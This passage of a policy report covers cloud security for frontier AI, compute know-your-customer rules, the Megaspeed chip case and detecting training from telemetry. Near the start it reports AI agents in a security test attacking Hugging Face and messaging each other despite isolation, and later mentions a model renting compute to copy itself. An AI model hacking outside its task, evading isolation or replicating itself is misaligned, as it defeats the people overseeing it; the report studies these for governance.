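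The more reassuring half of the verdict has held up less well than the other, because it depends on skilled attackers being scarce, and AI models can now supply some of the skill. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their models showed that they could carry out attacks without human instruction. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

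This doesn't show that an AI model could steal weights from a hyperscaler. Hugging Face is a much smaller company, and the agents were running inside one of the world's best-equipped AI laboratories, with resources an ordinary criminal lacks. But RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker could do were for 2024, and it warned that they might change substantially. If a small criminal group can rent or steal a model that finds and exploits flaws, the group may become as dangerous as a syndicate. A provider that was safe from opportunists at SL2 might then need SL3 to keep out the same people. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they also have to fix them on every machine before an attacker gets in.

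The Hugging Face attack also came from an unusual direction. Providers isolate customers mainly to stop them from interfering with one another, and use firewalls mostly against outsiders. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. A provider that hosts such agents may have to restrain software that a customer started but can't fully control.

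### What the law already requires

Some customers can insist on better security because the law requires it. US rules on health records and defence data require the data centres that hold them to take particular precautions. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. Heim and colleagues suggest it as an example for frontier AI. A government could require providers to meet an enhanced standard before they host frontier training, and enforce it by making them register or by making it a condition of a licence to buy AI chips.

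Outside inspection is inconsistent even for defence data. US arms regulations require companies to keep this data from foreigners, but cloud providers cannot get a formal certificate of compliance. Many still choose to have a FedRAMP-certified auditor check them.

Europe has chosen general laws on essential services. The EU's NIS2 directive covers data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The UK has regulated cloud services since 2018 but not data centres as such, and it is now extending its rules to match the EU's, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The bill was close to becoming law by 24 November 2026, when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports.

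The bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the centre only for its own needs. It would apply to foreign operators that provide the service in the UK, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise them. According to Mondaq, Microsoft has complained that a cloud company running its own data centres might be regulated twice for the same operations, once as a cloud service and once as a data centre.

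The 1-megawatt threshold is low, at about a hundredth of the power that the largest class of data centre draws. It would cover nearly every site that matters for frontier AI, along with many unrelated ones. The 10-megawatt threshold is more of a problem, because electrical capacity is a sensible guide to how much disruption a failure would cause but a poor guide to what could be stolen. An AI company with a 5-megawatt data centre for its own use would be exempt, although it could easily store the weights of a frontier model there.

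Disruption is also a danger. Heim and colleagues worry that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services at once. The attacker might not need to attack the model itself. Data centres depend on cooling, and hackers recently spoiled food at European supermarket chains by tampering with refrigeration temperature settings, according to ITPro. The UK bill's definition of a data centre service includes the cooling and electricity supply.

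The bill would also widen providers' duties to tell customers about significant incidents. This would help AI developers, who can't see the provider's half of the system and might not otherwise learn of a break-in there. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with the details to follow in later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The government is also looking at ways to identify and report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). These would be particularly informative for weight theft, since a developer may only ever suffer one successful theft.

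Governments can also reward better security. Under the UK's Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, a data centre that the government considers "strategic" can get help connecting to the electricity grid faster. To qualify, it must meet cyber standards above the baseline and share information with the National Cyber Security Centre, among other conditions, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Developers of large sites badly need power, so this help may persuade them to spend more on security than a modest fine would. But the government has not yet decided which sites count as strategic.

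A bill that Singapore's parliament passed in October 2026 will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. The regulator will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

None of these laws is mainly about preventing foreign states from stealing frontier models. They should improve security at careless operators, which is worthwhile, but a provider could probably comply with most of them and still be far from SL4.

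### Fewer and richer targets

If a few providers hold most of the world's frontier models, a thief who breaks into one provider might steal several models at once. States have good reason to invest in such an attack. According to RAND, they develop hacking tools once and use them repeatedly, so each further theft costs them little. If all of a provider's customers share software with a flaw, a state could use the same tool against every one of them.

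Financial regulators have a similar worry about outages. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the UK Treasury recently designated five more companies as "critical third parties", suppliers so important to finance that the Bank of England and two other regulators jointly oversee their services.

Heim and colleagues reply that customers of a large provider benefit from economies of scale. Guards, firmware specialists and a 24-hour security team cost about the same whether they protect one developer or ten. Most customers could not achieve even the provider's basic security on their own. A state that wanted a particular model would still want it if the developer moved to a smaller data centre, and would probably find it easier to steal there.

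I would give the reply more weight for ordinary attackers than for states, but

 the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of concentration. Keeping few copies of each model is good security. RAND wants developers to hold all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and regards this as a precondition for many other protections. Putting many developers on the same machines is a separate decision, and it is the one that lets a single flaw expose them all. A provider can avoid much of that danger by giving each frontier developer its own hardware, and RAND already calls for dedicated devices for weights at SL3.

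Commercial demand makes it hard to limit the number of copies of a model. A developer with millions of users needs its model in many data centres, and may rent from two or three providers to get enough chips. Every site needs the same protection, because a thief has to find only one that lacks it. The risk is greater where the local government might steal the model. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services carry out operations on their own soil, which is one reason for governments to attach security conditions to exports of AI chips.

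## How would a provider establish who its customer is, and what records would it keep?

A provider can guard a model well while knowing little about who is behind the company that trained it. When Egan and Heim published their proposal in 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. They proposed a version of banks' "know your customer" rules for providers, covering only customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model.

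### Who gets checked

Egan and Heim suggest initially setting the threshold at roughly the compute used for GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had needed that much at the time. Providers without enough chips to reach the threshold would have no new duties. Egan and Heim think companies that use their own chips should perhaps keep the same records, but leave this to further research.

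In advice to the US Commerce Department in December 2023, Heim and Egan accepted a higher starting point of 10^26 operations, which no existing model had reached. The figure came from a presidential order on AI issued that October.

Egan and Heim want the provider to track each customer's total compute from its billing records and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A cluster of 20,000 chips that together perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. The provider would get the first warning after about 72 days and the second after about 116, leaving four weeks to finish the checks. If the customer has not passed them by then, the provider ends the customer's access.

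Providers should usually know much earlier. Chips are scarce, so a customer that wants thousands of them has to ask in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

A customer's total compute use can include more than the training run for a single model. Developers also run experiments and start again, and Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times as much compute as the training run itself. A customer could therefore cross the threshold with a model that needed only a quarter of that much compute. This hardly matters for an identity check, since the customer is just checked a little early. It would matter more if crossing the threshold meant that the developer needed a licence.

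Egan and Heim want the threshold to be reviewed regularly. The government could lower it as training became more efficient, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

### What the provider asks and reports

A customer above the threshold would have to supply much of what a bank asks for: proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, the company's governing documents, and the names of its directors and senior managers. Egan and Heim's proposal also includes dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity document numbers for key staff and beneficial owners. The provider would check these details against government registries at home and abroad.

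The provider would also ask in general terms what the compute was for, and keep watching for changes. For example, a customer that had said it was serving an existing model might start using its chips in a way that looked more like training. The provider would record each time it granted or refused compute above the threshold.

The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Some of the suggested criteria are easy to apply, such as whether the customer appears on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US exports. Customers would also match the profile if they requested far more compute than today's leading models require, or if the source of their funding was unclear, in which case the provider could demand an explanation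 before continuing the service.

Other criteria are much vaguer. A customer might match the profile because its board has "significant ties" to a country of concern, or because it exchanges large amounts of data with one. Many AI researchers have studied or worked in China, and a provider that feared a fine would probably report a company when in doubt, as banks do. The government would have to define these ties narrowly to get useful reports.

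Egan and Heim also want a new unit in the Commerce Department to design the scheme with industry and run it, with enough outside expertise that it does not depend on the companies it regulates. Antitrust authorities would explain what competing providers may tell one another about suspicious customers. Because few customers would be above the threshold, officials could also investigate some of them directly, which would help identify who is behind a shell company when a provider could not do so alone.

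### What providers already know

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and talked to people in the industry. They found that providers already collect most of the relevant information to send bills, sell services, detect fraud and comply with the law. The table shows what a regulator could learn from each kind of record.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
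|---|---|---|
| Names, company documents, tax number | Which company signed the contract | Who controls the company, or who uses the account |
| Card or bank details | Who pays the bill | Where the payer got the money |
| Internet address, time zone, device, language | Where the users appear to be | Where they really are, if they connect through a machine elsewhere |
| Number and type of chips ordered | Whether the customer could train a large model | Whether it did |
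| Hours of use | The most compute that any one project can have used | How the customer divided it between projects |
| Volume of data sent in and out | Whether machines elsewhere may have taken part in the work | What the data contained |

Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the identity information they give a provider, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of how many chips they used and for how long. A provider can therefore be much more certain of how much compute a customer used than of who the customer is.

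### What the records are for

Some uses of these records do not require names. A government could use anonymous totals to compare how much compute universities and companies have, and decide whether to fund more for research. The EU already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance.

Heim and Egan would also have US providers report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for, including use below the threshold. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders might mean that developers were splitting up large projects, or that they were sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The totals would be less informative about customers who bought through a company in another country, because their orders would count towards the wrong region.

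Records that name a provider's customers let a regulator connect compute to a company it can hold responsible. If the law required frontier developers to have a licence, a provider could check its large customers against the list of licence holders. An export ban on a particular laboratory would be almost impossible to apply in the cloud without verified customer names.

Investigators would need the records most after something had gone wrong. Suppose criminals attack a hospital with a powerful AI model that nobody admits to making. Specialists estimate from the model that its training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and ended within the past year. Investigators ask the large providers which customers used that much compute in the months before, and perhaps get 15 names. Most of those customers can account for their usage, so the investigators can concentrate on the few that can't.

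The usage records alone would not prove which of those customers trained the model. Its developer might also be innocent, if somebody else stole the model or altered a published one. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training it, so whoever did that might not be among the large customers. The records would still give investigators a list of 15 companies to start with, and a developer that broke the law is unlikely to have kept honest records of its own.

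Heim and colleagues found that how long providers currently keep records depends on the type of record and on what the law or the business requires. Providers stop needing records for billing soon after the customer pays, but a model may stay in use for years, and copies of it can circulate even longer. A provider that deletes all its records when the contract ends might have none left by the time someone is harmed.

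A sensible compromise would be for the provider to keep each customer's identity and total usage for a long time and delete detailed logs much sooner. The records it kept would need little storage and reveal little about the customer's methods. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could see high-level usage data on request but detailed records only for enforcement or legal proceedings.

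### A customer behind a customer

All of this assumes that the provider's customer is the one using the chips. Suppose a military laboratory on the Entity List wants to rent 2,000 advanced chips. It pays a businessman to register a company in Singapore, with himself as the only director and, on paper, the only owner. The new company rents the chips from a reseller in Malaysia, which gets them from a large US cloud provider.

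The cloud provider checks the reseller and finds a real business with known owners. The reseller checks the Singapore company and finds that its certificate of incorporation and its director's passport are genuine. The laboratory's engineers connect through a server in Singapore, so their internet address matches the company's location. Both firms have checked honestly, but neither has heard of the laboratory.

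The cloud provider has missed it partly because its contract is with the reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate the companies to which a customer sublets compute, and a 2024 US draft rule would have required foreign resellers to identify their customers. But even if the cloud provider saw every document the reseller held, it would learn only the businessman's name, and a company registry would confirm that he is the registered owner.

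To find out who is behind a one-man company with no other business that wants 2,000 chips, somebody has to ask why it needs them and who is paying. Banks doing enhanced due diligence sometimes commission an intelligence report on a customer's owners. Heim and colleagues think compute providers may need similar methods when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity. A provider could afford such a report for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, but hardly for one worth a few thousand.

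Some customers buy small contracts through intermediaries. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents from the previous year and found at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that it bought through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to the Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). The account gave the university access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China.

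The purchase did not break US rules, which then restricted exports of chips but not access to them through the cloud. AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws. The Reuters report does not show whether AWS knew who was using the account. Reuters found the deal because the university had published its procurement papers, which a private company would have had no reason to do.

Egan and Heim's scheme would not have caught this purchase, because $28,000 is about 1/1,800 of their figure for the cost of training GPT-4. They would probably not mind, because they see little strategic danger in a Chinese organisation using a few advanced chips. They also suggest combining their scheme with lighter identity checks on all cloud customers, but such a check might have gone no further than Yunda.

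A bigger request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* names the company that won the contract, but Reuters could not find out which cloud provider was involved. The procurement document dates from April 2024, and the Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List in May. A provider that checked the list only when it opened an account would have found nothing, so providers have to recheck existing customers whenever the list changes.

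A provider's usage records are better evidence of which chips a customer used than the customer's tender documents, which describe what it hoped to get. A vocational college in Fujian bought an AWS account that, according to its tender, gave access to more than 4,000 A100s. AWS told Reuters that most of the money was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used none of the restricted chips, which it could establish from its usage records. The purchase was for 85,000 yuan (about $12,000), which could not have paid for much time on a cluster that large anyway.

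### Megaspeed

In the most prominent current case, US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, of helping China obtain restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a US research group that traces illicit trade, cites reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS also found that the company has a complicated set of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

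US officials have looked into whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China, which would break export rules. They have also looked into whether it kept the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and let customers in China use them remotely. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the chips appeared to be serving Chinese customers this way, according to Reuters reporter Cherney.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, though a Malaysian ministry is still investigating. Singapore is also still investigating. Police there questioned Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but released her because they found no basis for prosecution,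 according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

Anyone who checked Megaspeed's ownership would have found very few names. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from business filings that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, registered in October 2023. The filings list the same two people as the only officers of both companies, and Swiftdata shares an address with one of these officers. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

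A provider would have found it harder to establish who ran the company. According to press reports, Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023. Yet US investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left that August.

These facts should have prompted questions about where the money came from, but they don't show that anyone broke the law. Ordinary companies have parent companies with few officers, and other AI clouds have grown extremely fast. A provider that refused every young company with sudden funding and a simple ownership chart would turn away much of the AI industry.

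The hardware also passed through several companies. Tom's Hardware reports allegations that Megaspeed bought servers from Aivres, the US subsidiary of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix allegedly ran the servers, and a data-centre landlord housed equipment for the group until it removed the group as a tenant. Nvidia, Aivres and the landlord could each have known the next company in the chain without knowing who was using the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client.

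Megaspeed's case also shows a gap in a scheme that relies on providers. As a compute provider, Megaspeed would have had to check its customers and keep records on them. But if the suspicions are right, it was helping the Chinese users it would have been responsible for identifying.

The US government has far greater powers than a provider, yet it took a long time to act against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and officials inspected the company's premises. The department did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List until November 2026, according to The Korea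 Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Even then, the department did not claim that chips had gone to China. The rule refers to a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The joint statement on the criminal investigation announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

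A customer's ownership may matter even when the customer is not on any list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS later suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. The rule adds the listed owners' shares together, so it would cover a customer in which three listed companies each held 20%. Banks have to identify only owners who hold at least 25%, so a provider that copied their test could miss all three companies and serve a customer that the rule was meant to exclude.

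### Forged papers

Generative AI makes it easier to forge a passport scan, an invoice or a company website, so a provider that judges documents by their appearance will probably accept more fakes. It can do better by checking a document's number with the issuing authority, and by meeting the customer in person before signing a very large contract. Neither is very practical for a small account that someone opens online in ten minutes.

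A customer might be an AI model. Egan and Heim imagine one trying to rent computing power so that it can copy itself, and they want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This check would be weak if the model could also produce the documents needed to pass it.

For the largest customers, though, forgery is probably a smaller problem than genuine documents that reveal too little. The businessman in the example above did not need forged documents, and nobody has suggested that Megaspeed's filings were forged, so better software for spotting false passports would not have helped in either case.

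### Should domestic customers be included?

The 2023 presidential order told the Commerce Department to make US providers identify foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. US developers had to report their own training runs. Heim and colleagues propose that providers also identify large domestic customers, because a US company can just as easily produce a dangerous model. The government could then compare a developer's reports with its provider's records.

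Domestic customers have stronger legal grounds to object to government access to their records, but the provider could keep the records without sending them all to the government.

A rule that covered only foreign customers would also be easy to avoid, because a foreign buyer can form a US company. Without a federal ownership register, a provider would have to ask every large customer who owns it just to find out which ones were foreign.

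## Can a provider tell what its machines are being used for?

A provider that has verified a customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer does with the chips. Proposed rules for frontier AI mostly apply to developers that train models above a certain size, so the provider has to find out what kind of work the customer is doing and how much compute it uses. Heim and colleagues call these tasks workload classification and compute accounting. The provider has to do both without looking at the customer's code or data, which providers normally access only with permission, to keep their machines working, or when the law requires it.

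### What the work looks like from outside

A training run repeats one short step many times. Each chip takes its share of the data, runs the model forward to get predictions, then works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips then exchange their results and update the weights, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

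As a result, power draw during training follows a repeating cycle, rising while the chips calculate and falling while they exchange data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle with steps of about a second. In the model, the chips calculate for 55% to 80% of each step, and their power draw drops by about 30% during the exchange.

Inference has no backward pass. The chips process the user's prompt in a brief burst of heavy computation, then generate the answer one token at a time, which draws less power. Requests arrive irregularly, so the machines don't all peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of headroom below the maximum power, compared with about 21% for inference.

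Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, so it uses chips in the same kind of pattern as the original training, but usually fewer of them and for less time. Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a training step makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

The table shows roughly what a provider would expect to see for a large model.

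| Signal | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered | Tens of thousands on one fast network | Usually far fewer | One group for training, often a larger one for making attempts | Many small groups, each running a copy of the model |
| Hours of use | Weeks or months without a break | Hours or days | Days or weeks | As long as the service runs |
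| Power draw | High, with a regular dip at each step | Regular, with slower and deeper dips | A mixture | Varies with users' requests |
| Chip utilisation | Fairly constant | Fairly constant | Uneven, because one group often waits for the other | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular | Regular, on a smaller scale | Attempts go one way and updated weights the other | Mostly among the machines that share a copy |
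| Traffic with the internet | Little | Little | Usually little | Constant |

A provider gets the first two signals from its billing records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and found that providers often already collected measurements of whole clusters and individual machines, which helped them optimise their services. A provider can meter electricity and network traffic from outside the machine, but it generally needs some software access to the rented machine to read the utilisation of a particular chip.

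### A process in four steps

Heim and colleagues outline how a provider might use these signals. The provider would first list the clusters it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and in reasonable time. Most providers specialise in a few kinds of hardware, so the list should be short, and the provider could ignore customers who use anything else.

Next, the provider would collect examples by running or simulating known training jobs, inference jobs and other work on each type of cluster and recording the measurements. This is the expensive part, because a provider that sets aside 30,000 chips for a week of test runs can't rent them out during that time. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their recordings.

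The provider would then use the examples to write rules that separate the categories. A rule might be a simple threshold, such as a minimum number of chips that run in sync for at least a week. The provider could also train a classifier, a program that learns the differences from the recordings.

Finally, it would apply the rules to real customers. It would check the identity of anyone who wanted one of the listed clusters and ask what they planned to use it for. Once the work began, it would compare the automatic classification with the customer's answer. Its staff would look into any disagreement and any case where the classifier was unsure.

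Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and inference in this way. They don't make the same claim for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey also published in 2024, listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify workloads as training, inference or unrelated to AI.

### What the experiments found

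The best evidence available to Heim and colleagues came from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tang, Chen and colleagues published recordings of 3,430 jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). The jobs involved ten types of neural network, in 26 variants, and ran on Nvidia V100 chips, which are now several generations old. Seven sensors on each chip recorded measurements including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw.

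The challenge was to identify the variant from about a minute of readings. The researchers' best attempt was right 93% of the time, using a minute from the middle of each job. Readings from the start were usually less informative, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the model. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, summarised the readings from the whole job and raised the accuracy to just over 95%.

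Every labelled job was a training job, so the 95% figure measures how accurately a program can tell one kind of training from another. It doesn't measure how well the program can tell training from inference. The figure may also be slightly too high. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the recordings into training and test sets by chip. If so, the program could have been tested on one chip after learning from another chip on the same job.

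Heim and colleagues also had doubts, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more standardised software and data than real customers would use, and on only a few hardware configurations.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell AI training from other uses of a GPU, the distinction a regulator would care about. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier used nine readings that the GPUs produce anyway, taken once a second.

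The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second stretches of these runs. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of everything else for training. When trained on any eight of the nine GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. But the largest machines tested had only eight GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands of times as many.

The readings are useful only if nobody has tampered with them. A provider that controls the underlying software can stop its customers from altering them. An outside inspector has a harder job, because the provider could alter the readings before passing them on.

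Power draw avoids much of this difficulty, since an inspector can measure it with separate equipment. Heim and colleagues cite older studies that classified supercomputer jobs from power data alone about as accurately as the MIT work did. Gargiulo and Kulp applied the same idea to an Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise.

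That experiment used a single chip and a probe that took ten million readings a second. Few data centre operators would want a probe like that on every GPU, so Kimpson and colleagues asked what an inspector could learn from one meter for the whole facility, which would measure the combined power draw of many jobs.

The test used simulated power readings because no recordings from a real facility were available. In the simulation, one large job drew 90% of the power that went to AI, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs drew the rest. The rhythm of the large job's power draw sped up and slowed down, as happens in real facilities when a part overheats or a network link gets congested. A test that looked for a fixed rhythm failed once the speed varied much. A sonar method that follows a signal as it drifts detected at least 96% of the undisguised training runs from five minutes of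 readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

This result is encouraging because such a meter would be cheap and easy to install, but it comes from a simulation. The training part of the model is based on published measurements. The inference part is the researchers' own, and nobody has checked it against real traces, which matters because false alarms come from inference.

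A customer might also disguise its training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned to recognise every disguise they showed it, but it detected only 43% to 87% of the training hidden with new methods by people who had studied an earlier version. However, disguises slow training or increase the compute it needs. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a small test on a tiny model by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If the lower figure held for a frontier model, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips, but someone may yet find a disguise that requires less extra compute.

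### Why 95% may not be enough

Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads, of which 10 are legally reportable training runs and 990 are inference or ordinary computing. A classifier has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of the reportable runs, and 95% specificity, so it leaves 95% of the rest unflagged.

If a classifier correctly classifies 95% of both reportable and non-reportable workloads, and 10 of a provider's 1,000 workloads are reportable, it will on average flag 9.5 of those 10 and 49.5 of the other 990. Only about one in six of these 59 alarms is correct, because non-reportable workloads far outnumber reportable ones.

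The table repeats the calculation with the newer results, as if the published rates applied to whole workloads.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, single GPUs and small groups | 98.9% | 96.94% | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | 96% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 49% |

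A provider could tolerate 50 false alarms if each one led only to a phone call. Reporting them all to the government, or switching off the customers' machines, would be much worse. Heim and colleagues suspected that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of a false report to a regulator.

The provider can remove most of the false alarms without improving the classifier, by using its billing records to rule out the many customers who haven't had enough chips for long enough to carry out a reportable training run. If that leaves 40 of the 1,000 customers, only 30 of the remaining workloads are innocent, and the classifier will wrongly flag 1.5 of them on average, while the number of true alarms stays at 9.5.

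The provider can also measure for longer than 30 seconds or five minutes, because a frontier training run lasts for weeks. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's readings, their method raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, the 990 innocent workloads would produce one or two false alarms.

Repeated measurement removes random errors, but some innocent work may look like training every day. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of batch inference, in which a company runs a model on a large collection of documents or test questions with no users waiting. The machines may process one batch after another in a regular cycle that resembles training. A longer recording would only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, so the provider would have to ask the customer about the work.

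A provider with a classifier that identified every training run correctly would still need to know how large each run was, because some of the 990 workloads at a real provider would be training runs too small to report.

### Counting the operations

Compute accounting rests on the same multiplication as the earlier example of a 20,000-chip cluster:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

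Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. Chips never reach 100% for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or one another.

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the formula. A theoretical estimate uses the number of chips and the hours from the customer's bill, the chips' listed peak speed, and an assumed typical utilisation. An empirical estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, for example from counters in each chip that record how many instructions it has carried out.

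Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach the 10^26 operations in the US presidential order of 2023. But this is probably too many chips. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. Each chip would therefore perform

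989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 38,000 chips. With 60,000, the customer would reach the threshold in 57 days.

The figure of 60,000 implies that each chip has a peak speed of only about 630 trillion operations per second. Heim and colleagues don't state the speed they used. They may have taken it from the A100, an older chip that can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but this is a guess. The difference matters because a provider that looked only for customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one that could do the same work with 38,000.

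Utilisation makes a large difference too. At 100%, about 13,000 H100s would be enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a provider can rule out any customer that had fewer. At 50%, the customer would need about 26,000. A provider that sees only the bill can't be sure whether a customer with 30,000 chips crossed the threshold without taking measurements.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format the customer uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If a provider assumes 16-bit numbers and the customer uses 8-bit ones at the same utilisation, the true total will be twice the estimate. The provider can ask the customer which format it uses, but can't tell from the bill.

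Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The chip's counters include the repeated work, but a developer may leave it out when calculating how many operations training required, so the two totals could differ even if the developer is honest. A rule with a numerical threshold needs to specify which operations count.

An electricity meter is a poor substitute for these counters for measuring how much work the chips did. The energy an operation takes varies with the type of number, the data and the chip's settings, so power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing a customer could have hidden.

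Even an exact total of the compute a customer used doesn't show how the customer divided it between projects, but network traffic can help. The machines in a training run have to exchange data at every step, so two groups of machines that never communicate are probably not working on the same run at the same time. It is harder to tell how the compute was divided if the customer trains a model in stages or spreads the work over several providers.

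### Does reinforcement learning blur the categories?

The classification studies treat training and inference as different activities. Reinforcement learning combines them, and developers now rely on it to teach models to reason through difficult problems.

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, reports that generating attempts took 91% of the training time for a model learning mathematics and 84% for one learning to program. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, as it would when answering a user. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers generate these attempts with the same software they use to serve the public.

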